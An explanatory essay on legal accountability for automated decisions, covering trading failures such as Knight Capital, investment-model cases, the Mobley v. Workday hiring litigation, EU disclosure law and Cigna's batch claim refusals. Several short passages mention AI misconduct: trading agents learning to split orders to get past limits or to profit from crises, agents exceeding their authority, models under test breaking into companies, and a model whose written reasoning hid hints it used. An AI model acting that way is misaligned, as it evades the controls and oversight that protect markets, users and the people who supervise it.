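Knight Capital Americas, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it made a mistake that cost it more than $460 million. The SEC described the mistake in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router, called SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if activated.

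In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight rolled the code out in stages from 27 July, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the rollout, and nobody noticed the mistake.

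At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of employees. It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, each mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Senior staff saw a huge position building in an account that had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

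The technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so those servers started running Power Peg too. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. Knight merged with a rival within a year.

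Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, accept a censure and hire an independent consultant. According to the SEC (2013), the case was its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The SEC based the case on missing controls. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those going in, had no firm-wide capital limit that could stop an order, and didn't require anyone to double-check a software release. The SEC didn't have to show that anybody at Knight meant to disrupt the market or foresaw what Power Peg would do. It did call the violations "willful", but under American securities law that only means that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

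A chief executive's certificate is meant to make a senior person find out whether the controls work, but Knight's was of little use. Its chief executive signed one in March 2012, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had missed. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him, all believing that Knight was complying. It had been in breach since July 2011, when the rule took effect, and none of the nine people who signed had discovered this.

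### A typing error at Citigroup

Knight's failure began with software, but one at Citigroup's London trading business began with a trader's error. On 2 May 2022 the trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls* (Financial Institutions News, 2024) reports that the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices in the Nordic countries briefly crashed.

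The system generated 711 warning messages for the trader in a single pop-up window. The window showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss all the messages without scrolling down.

In May 2024 Britain's two main financial regulators fined the firm a total of £61,646,200, after a 30% discount for settling (Foot Anstey, *Enforcement Watch*). The Prudential Regulation Authority imposed the larger fine, for breaches of its algorithmic trading rule and of more general duties of care and risk management (*Final Notice*, 2024). This was its first action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case. The FCA, whose fine was smaller, said that the failings had "risked creating a disorderly market".

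The regulators fined the firm because a working control would have made the trader's typing error harmless. The Nordic crash led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, to review such controls across Europe, and it drew the same lesson. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), every firm that trades by algorithm must have a "hard block", and a limit that a trading desk can override doesn't count as one.

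### Models that manage clients' money

The brokers and banks in these cases mostly lost their own money. An investment manager trades with its clients' money, and it owes them a duty to act in their interests and tell them about anything important. The regulator therefore has more grounds for taking action against an investment manager.

AXA Rosenberg, a Californian investment manager, relied on a model that picked shares largely without human involvement. One part estimated risks, and another, the optimiser, weighed them against expected returns. In 2007 two programmers made a mistake in linking the two parts. Some risks arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the optimiser did not convert them to the same scale. A risk of 5% written as 0.05 looks a hundred times too small if read as a percentage. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the error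 effectively removed one of the model's main protections, and nobody had independently checked the programmers' work.

An employee found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. According to the SEC (2011), the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told those who knew to keep quiet. Clients were already complaining that their portfolios held too much in particular industries, and the firm blamed market volatility. When a director asked about the model's performance in October, Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive learned of the error in November, after the firm had fixed it. Clients learned of it in April 2010, after the SEC had announced an inspection.

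The error affected 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios and caused about $217 million in losses. The firm repaid all of it and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. The SEC (2012) described these as its first cases arising from errors in a quantitative investment model. In a separate lawsuit, investors agreed to settle for a further $65 million, subject to court approval, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011). The firm's assets fell from about $70 billion to $29 billion in eighteen months, partly because clients left.

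Most of the charges against the firm required only negligence, but the case centered on the cover-up. If the employee had never found the mistake, clients would have lost at least as much money, and the SEC would have had little to allege beyond poor compliance procedures.

The SEC's January 2025 case against Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, centred on the firm's procedures. Staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to a database that stored settings for some of the firm's trading models. The SEC found that the firm took four years to deal with the problem, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties for this and for agreements that could have discouraged departing employees from reporting misconduct.

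In the meantime, one of its modellers, Jian Wu, had allegedly used this access to secretly change at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), he made them copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models and told the firm that they were original. His bonuses depended on the models' success. The changes allegedly cost some clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. Prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day as the SEC's action and described Wu as a fugitive, according to Foley's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

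Wu had denied responsibility in a 2023 court filing, blaming the losses on Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and saying that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. If he is right about the controls, that supports the case against the firm more than it helps him. The regulator could penalise the firm for leaving the database open without proving anything about Wu.

An English case suggested that clients who sue for themselves have a harder time. In 2017 VWM, the investment vehicle of the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan, let Tyndaris, a manager based in Monaco, trade with its money using a system called K1. K1 analysed news and social media, predicted investors' mood and sent instructions to trade American share futures. In February 2018 it lost more than $20 million in one day. VWM stopped the trading, and Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM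 counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated K1's abilities and how thoroughly it had tested the system.

Lawyers hoped that *Tyndaris v VWM* would produce the first judgment on losses caused by an AI-run investment, but the parties reportedly settled before trial. VWM based its claim on what people had told Li about K1, because a bad day's trading doesn't prove that anyone was careless. A regulator with a list of required controls could have asked for the test records directly.

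### What the rules achieve and where they stop

The strength of this approach is that the firm always answers, even if the software acted unexpectedly, an employee was dishonest or a supplier wrote the code. ESMA tells firms that buy algorithms that they remain "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules. An inspector can also find the required fault in a company's files, often without understanding the model.

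The penalties can be small compared with a firm's losses or profits. Knight's $12 million penalty was under 3% of what the mistake had already cost it. The fines on Citigroup's London business came to about three days of the whole group's 2023 profit. Suppose a tighter limit would reduce a trading agent's profits by $20 million a year, and omitting it brings a 2% annual risk of an $80 million fine. The expected fine is $1.6 million a year, so the fine alone gives the firm no financial reason to adopt the limit. The firm might still adopt it for fear of losing its own money, but that fear doesn't cover harm to others.

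Regulators also tend to discover missing controls only after an accident. Knight had broken the rule for over a year before its router failed. A smaller failure in October 2011 had already cost it nearly $7.5 million, but the firm fixed only that fault and didn't consider whether similar errors could get through elsewhere.

Few individuals are held responsible for failures to supervise trading systems. The SEC's case against Knight named no individual, and the chief executive paid no penalty for his defective certificate. Rosenberg lost his career and Wu faces prosecution, but both for alleged deception rather than weak supervision. An executive who fails to build a control but deceives no one is much less likely to be punished, except in Britain, where the Senior Managers Regime can hold her personally responsible. American rules require people who design or significantly modify trading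 algorithms to register with FINRA, which at least identifies them in advance.

Other traders harmed by a firm's errors get very little compensation. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, but the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. The SEC acknowledged that some participants got worse prices and others better ones, but the penalty went to the US Treasury. AXA Rosenberg's and Two Sigma's clients recovered their losses because they had a relationship with the firm and the firm could calculate what it owed them. Someone who sold shares in Stockholm during the Citigroup crash had no such relationship with Citigroup, and Citigroup could not calculate what it owed them.

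### Software that keeps learning

Knight's router was a deterministic program, and a competent test of Power Peg would have exposed the fault. The rules on testing and approval rely on software behaving in use as it did in the test, as a deterministic program does. Order limits and kill switches do not rely on this and work equally well on a trained model, because they apply to the order regardless of the reasons for it.

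ESMA tried to adapt the testing rules in a February 2026 briefing, which it describes as nonbinding (ESMA, 2026). Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, and ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that should prompt them to consider retesting. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. Because compliance staff must understand the algorithms in general terms, firms should be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

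The warning about small changes is the most useful part but hard to apply. If a model retrains every night, a designated person can't review it carefully every morning, and approval becomes a formality. A better control would be to compare the model's behaviour with that of the last version the firm fully tested, and to stop the model automatically when the difference exceeds a set amount. RTS 6 allows this but does not clearly require it.

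A model may also learn to get around a limit. ESMA says that traders must not split a blocked order into smaller ones to get it through. An agent rewarded for completing sales could learn to do this even if it has no information that the practice is forbidden, so firms need limits on the total as well as on each order. RTS 6 and Rule 15c3-5 both already require such limits.

Firm-by-firm controls can't deal with many models making the same mistake. If fifty funds' models all sell on the same signal, each may stay within its limits while the market collapses. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised this danger in April 2025. It also warned that a model might learn that it profits from crises and act to make them more likely. The FCA still holds that existing rules are enough.

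American regulators have mostly issued warnings. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA noted that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and reason in so many steps that firms struggle to reconstruct what happened. It suggested that firms track agents' actions and restrict what they can do, but the report created no new duties. The SEC had already withdrawn, in June 2025, a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to address conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with investors.

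### Lending, hiring and insurance

Trading suits this kind of regulation unusually well. Orders pass through a few gateways, firms need licences, and the most dangerous errors show up as numbers that are far too large. In mortgage lending, however, a wrong refusal looks exactly like a correct one, so no limit on individual decisions would catch it. The control has to be statistical, such as an alarm when refusals for one group of applicants rise well above the rate expected from their finances.

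Lenders could meet similar duties because they are already licensed and inspected, keep detailed records and can go back to human underwriters if they have to switch a model off. Insurers are in much the same position, and Colorado already requires life insurers to have a governance system for their algorithms and to test them for racial discrimination. The duties would be harder to apply to employers, because almost any business can hire people and no regulator inspects them routinely. New York City requires employers to obtain an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, but doesn't require them to stop using a tool that does badly.

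Lawmakers have begun to apply duties like those on trading systems to other automated decisions. The EU's AI Act requires testing, logging and human oversight for uses it lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment and the pricing of life and health insurance. ESMA confirms that algorithmic trading is not on the list, which is reviewed every year. Repayment will be the hardest part of trading supervision to copy, because losses elsewhere are harder to measure. AXA Rosenberg could compute what each portfolio had lost through the error in its investment model, but a lender whose model wrongly refused ten thousand people would have to estimate what they would have done with the money.

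## Suppliers, chains of AI agents and the evidence of who decided

A trading firm answers to its regulator for the algorithms it buys. Few other industries have such a clear rule, even though most of the software that companies use to make decisions combines the work of several businesses.

Suppose a retailer receives 40,000 applications for 900 jobs. A model developer trained the language model that reads them. A software supplier wrote the instructions for scoring each application out of 100, which deduct points for long gaps in employment. The retailer decided to interview only people who scored 70 or more, and an AI agent from a fourth company emails rejections to everyone else. An applicant who spent a year recovering from cancer scores 66. The developer has never heard of her, the supplier didn't set the cut-off, and the retailer didn't know about the deduction. Each can truthfully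 say it didn't decide to reject her. California's AB 316 lets companies in such a case blame each other, although it stops them from blaming the AI.

AI agents can make the chain much longer. Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes a person giving a task to one agent, which divides it among thousands of subagents. Farrar (2026) writes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that no human can then easily reconstruct who or what decided each step. Blycha and colleagues also consider agents from different organisations that pursue a shared goal by unlawful means, such as fixing prices.

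### How contracts move the loss

Companies in a chain usually agree in advance who will pay. Suppliers disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, so a wrong answer does not by itself break the contract. They also cap what they will pay if they do break it, often at one year's fees. The parties may agree indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses from a particular kind of claim. Large AI developers have offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims since 2023, but promises to cover unlawful decisions are much rarer.

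Suppose the retailer's rejected applicants sue it and win $10 million. The supplier's contract with the retailer caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, $200,000. The supplier pays the model developer $30,000 a year under a contract with the same kind of cap.

| | Pays | Recovers | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $10,000,000 | $200,000 | $9,800,000 |
| Supplier | $200,000 | $30,000 | $170,000 |
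| Model developer | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

The retailer bears 98% of the loss, although the supplier wrote the rule about employment gaps. Even this split assumes the retailer can prove that the supplier broke its contract with the retailer, and the supplier can prove that the developer broke its contract with the supplier. If the disclaimers are enforceable, the retailer bears the whole loss.

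Suppliers have a reasonable argument for caps. A company that earns $200,000 from a customer can't insure that customer against every lawsuit without charging far more, and the customer decides how to use the scores. But caps weaken the supplier's incentive to test. If the same flaw cost 50 customers $10 million each, the total loss would be $500 million and the supplier's share would be $8.5 million. A $20 million testing programme that prevented the flaw would save the supplier and its customers far more than it cost, but the supplier alone would lose money on it, and no single customer could run it.

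The law limits these contracts. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and most other exclusions in its standard terms must be reasonable. American courts may refuse to enforce an indemnity that undermines a discrimination statute. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a property company had built flats inaccessible to disabled people and tried to recover its costs from the architect. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because an owner that could pass on all its liability would have less reason to obey the law.

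These contracts also do not bind outsiders, a point the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz makes about consumers and regulators in an analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The cap therefore doesn't reduce what the retailer owes the applicants, but it can limit what they recover if the retailer runs out of money. If the retailer has $1 million left, they can hope for at most that sum plus the $200,000 from the supplier, and they may have to share both with other creditors. To recover the other $8.8 million, they need their own claim against the supplier.

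### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023 Derek Mobley brought that kind of claim against Workday, a Californian company that supplies recruitment software, rather than against the employers that used it. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and he says all of them rejected him. One job appeared to have the same requirements as the work he was already doing for that employer as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

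American discrimination statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him rewrite it. In July 2024, her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) allowed the central claims to proceed. She agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, such as rejecting applicants, Workday could be liable as their agent.

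The agent in this ruling is Workday itself, not its software. Because Workday is a legal person, Lin did not have to decide whether a program can be an agent. She focused on the task that employers had delegated, and saw no reason to treat a supplier differently because it used AI instead of human recruiters to do it.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a supplier that sells employers a tool it has secretly designed to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. Lin reasoned that if the supplier weren't liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be.

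She distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. The remaining claim was disparate impact, which requires showing that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, but not that anyone intended the harm. This makes discrimination law easier to apply to software than criminal law is.

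The court assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, so it did not find that Workday had discriminated. It was right to focus on the delegated task. But a supplier can respond by giving customers more settings to adjust and then arguing that it sells something like a spreadsheet, even if its own model still produces the scores.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim as a collective action, which each person must opt into. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin answered that allegedly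 widespread discrimination was no reason to keep the applicants from hearing about the case.

Two months later the judge extended the group to people assessed by HiredScore, a product that Workday acquired after Mobley sued, and told Workday to list the customers that had switched it on (HR Dive, a trade publication). Workday did not want applicants to see the list, and the judge let the company give it to an outside administrator, who would check whether each applicant was eligible to join (HR Dive, August 2025).

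In June 2026 she let further claims proceed under California law and the federal disability statute. One alleges that the software treats things such as gaps in employment as signs of illness, much like the deduction in the retailer's system. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and does not make hiring decisions.

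On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to bring other claims as class actions. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that its features came from two different companies, that each customer configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

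The age claim could also fail for a reason unrelated to AI. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the parties argued over whether an appeals court should consider this question immediately.

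### What applicants must prove, and where the proof is

To win on disparate impact, the applicants have to show a significant disparity between groups, identify a practice and show that it caused the disparity. At first Mobley had only his own rejections and the times they arrived. That was enough to begin discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data.

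Workday stores the applicants' data, but its contracts with customers forbid it to look at their confidential details without a court order. These terms sensibly protect privacy. They also mean that applicants can't get the figures just by asking Workday, so the court's power to order disclosure is essential.

Even with that power, the evidence may be incomplete. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that the data contains no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation. Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

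If that comparison were sound, it would be a serious problem for the plaintiffs, since a feature can't cause rejections where it is off. But applicants who sue are not a representative sample, and most applications fail anyway. A better test would compare how often younger and older applicants got interviews at employers that had the feature on and at employers that had it off. Lin has suggested using graduation years as a proxy where ages are missing.

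Few people can afford such a case. In January 2026 Mobley's lawyers, whom the judge had accused of unreasonable delays, were looking for other firms to join them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

### European rights to records and reasons

European courts generally order much less disclosure than American ones, so European law relies more on duties to keep records and explain decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems such as the retailer's must record events automatically. Suppliers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A company that uses a general-purpose system to rank applicants also takes on the supplier's duties. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules for such uses until December 2027.

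The logs will help regulators more than applicants. An authority can demand them, but the Act gives the rejected applicant no right to see them, and she may not suspect discrimination until after six months have passed. A log could also record her score of 66 without recording that she lost points for the gap.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives her more. When a company makes a significant decision about her entirely by automated means, she can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its assessment, and the agency invoked trade secrecy.

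The court held that the agency had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the agency believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy. National law could not give secrecy automatic priority.

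This suits chains of companies, because the phone company probably could not have explained a score it had bought. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it. Otherwise, a person refused by the bank would have a right only against the bank, which lacked the information, and not against the agency that had it.

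In the retailer's case, the applicant could learn that she would have scored 78 without the gap. That is good evidence about her own rejection, but it does not show how the system treated thousands of other people. The right also may not apply if a recruiter made the final decision.

Courts can also draw conclusions from a refusal to give information. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), a woman suspected that an employer had rejected her because of her sex, age and ethnic origin. The EU Court of Justice held that she was not entitled to know whom the employer had hired instead, but that a court could consider the employer's refusal to give her any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

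### Laws that reach the supplier

The EU has gone much further on physical harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every care.

Suppose an app tells a diabetic patient to take too much insulin because of a fault in an AI model that the app maker licensed from another company. The patient can sue both companies, and each may have to pay the full damages. A liability cap in the contract between the companies does not reduce what the patient gets, though it may affect how they later divide the cost.

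She still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose the relevant evidence they hold, with protection for trade secrets. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, if she shows that what it presumes is likely. The companies can contest these presumptions.

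The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so the rejected job applicant and the client in the overnight sale cannot use it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. It would have introduced similar disclosure orders for high-risk systems and a presumption that the fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. As a result, a European patient now has much better tools for proving what a supplier's software did than a European job applicant has.

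Two proposals in the US Congress, neither of them law, would also extend liability beyond the deployer. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Lori Trahan's separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

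The SAFE AI draft would be most useful after incidents like those of summer 2026, when models under test broke into companies that had no contract with the developer. Whether it would help the job applicant is less clear. The model that scored her followed the supplier's instructions, so the developer could argue that the action was intended or was not caused by its model. Liability for developers makes most sense where the model departs from everyone's instructions, because nobody further down the chain chose that behaviour and the developer is best placed to prevent it.

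### Tying each AI agent to someone

A claimant can't sue without knowing whether to sue the developer, the supplier or the deployer. To address this, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each instance of a system, such as one conversation with a chatbot, have an identifier that lets people who deal with it look up information about it. An identifier for the model alone would not be enough, because thousands of companies may run copies of the same model for different purposes.

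Tobin South and colleagues propose a way to record an agent's authority in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extend the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. The user issues a digital credential that identifies her and the agent and specifies what the agent may do. If her agent asks another agent to pay for a hotel, the hotel can check whether her permission covered the payment.

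Blycha and colleagues would add a legal register. Each AI agent would have an entry that links it to one or more legal persons and contains machine-readable terms, which software would check each time the agent acts. Withdrawing the agent's authority in the register would stop it from acting, and organisations would admit only registered agents to their systems. Another group of scholars would go further and place agents inside companies of their own.

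Website owners already have reason to want AI agents identified. Amazon sued Perplexity over a shopping agent that logged in to customers' accounts with their permission, and accused the company of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop this access while the case continued, because Amazon itself had not authorised it. Perplexity has appealed. An identifier that helps an injured person find a defendant would also help a dominant website block agents that send customers to its competitors.

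Identifiers help trace AI agents only if the people running them use them. Weinstock and his Harvard colleagues compare AI systems to animals, sorting them by how dangerous they are and whether somebody answers for them. Farrar reports that they would treat a city's advice chatbot like a Pomeranian and an AI system that prioritises emergency patients like a pit bull, both with owners who must pay for the harm. A dangerous system without an identifiable owner is a wolf. A register would work well for systems with identifiable owners, but it would miss the wolves. Requiring registration before an agent can use a bank or a large cloud provider would make it harder to run an unregistered agent, but the registered owner could still be a company with almost no money.

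### Which system acted, and why

The main objection to this tracing is that it shows which system acted but not why. A perfect register could show that version 4.1 of the supplier's software, running for the retailer, scored the applicant at 66 on a Tuesday afternoon, but not whether the model had also marked her down for something else. Asking the model would not reliably reveal this either. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers put hints into test questions, and when an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

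The objection is correct, but many legal claims don't depend on why a system acted as it did. A contract can bind a company whatever caused its software to accept the terms. A disparate impact claim depends on how a system affects different groups of people, and a product liability claim depends on whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

Tracing can also help find the reason. If the parties know the exact version of the model and still have it, an expert can run the same application again with the employment gap removed. If the score rises from 66 to 78, and repeated runs give similar results, the gap lowered the applicant's score by 12 points, whatever happened inside the model. For this purpose, a duty to preserve old versions would be more useful than a better identifier, because suppliers replace models often and a test on the new version may show nothing about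 the old one.

Reruns work less well for a long chain of agents that responded to live prices, websites and each other, because nobody can recreate those conditions exactly. Reruns also cannot show what the people who wrote the instructions intended, so for an offence that requires intent, investigators would still need those people's emails and testimony. The applicant would not need evidence of intent, because American disability law can make an employer liable for a test that screens out disabled people even if nobody meant it to.

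## Human sign-off on machine decisions

Organisations that want to keep a decision human most often rely on human sign-off, in which a person approves what software produced before it takes effect. The retailer whose software marked an applicant down for a gap in her employment could have a recruiter open a list of 400 names each evening and click "approve" before the rejections go out. The retailer could then say that a person had rejected the applicant, and that European rules on fully automated decisions did not apply. Whether sign-off works depends on whether the recruiter could realistically have refused to approve a rejection.

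### What turns approval into a decision

A reviewer needs authority to refuse, the underlying material, enough time, the competence to judge, and no penalty for disagreeing with the software. All five are necessary. A recruiter with ten years' experience can't spot a bad rejection if she sees only a name and a score of 66, or if she has three seconds to read the full application. If her manager counts every override against her, she will soon stop making them.

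The time a reviewer spends is the easiest part of a sign-off to check. If it takes four minutes to read an application properly, 400 rejections take almost 27 hours, so a recruiter who approves them all in an hour can't have read the applications properly. Her signature proves very little by itself. At one US agency, other people typed the head's signature on letters cancelling grants. Company directors who approve a forecast that nobody has tested are in much the same position as the recruiter.

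### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best real-world evidence comes from American health insurance, where policies and state laws often require a doctor to make any refusal on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had listed the illnesses for which it would accept certain tests and treatments. If a claim didn't match the list, the system marked it for refusal, and Cigna's doctors signed off the refusals in batches.

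According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", a former Cigna doctor told reporters. At three minutes a claim, the work would have taken about 45 full-time doctors for those two months. One doctor refused 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

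Cigna's doctors were competent and had the authority to refuse. But former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records, and Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Few people contest a sum that small, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

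Cigna disputes much of this. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors checked the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a refusal. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that the review takes place after treatment and that most patients pay nothing extra.

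It matters little whether the program is called AI, because a doctor who approves refusals unread decides no more when they come from a simple matching program than when they come from a language model. Cigna's better argument is that some mismatches need no medical judgment, because a doctor who read the whole file would still have to refuse the claim. That is probably true of many claims, but the van Terheyden case shows that it isn't true of all of them, and nobody can tell which claims it applies to without opening the file.

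Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The company argued that because its doctors had approved the decisions, they had made them, as its policies promised. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument, reasoning that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain words of the policies. He added that, as alleged, the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request and could not even oversee the algorithm.

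The judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding on whether Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified policy terms that entitled them to payment. A sham review doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong. Three of the six patients lost their claims about PxDx because a Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal comes with its own letter, the company had no such letters for these three, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

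By August 2026, two named patients remained in the case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court scheduled the trial for November 2027.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

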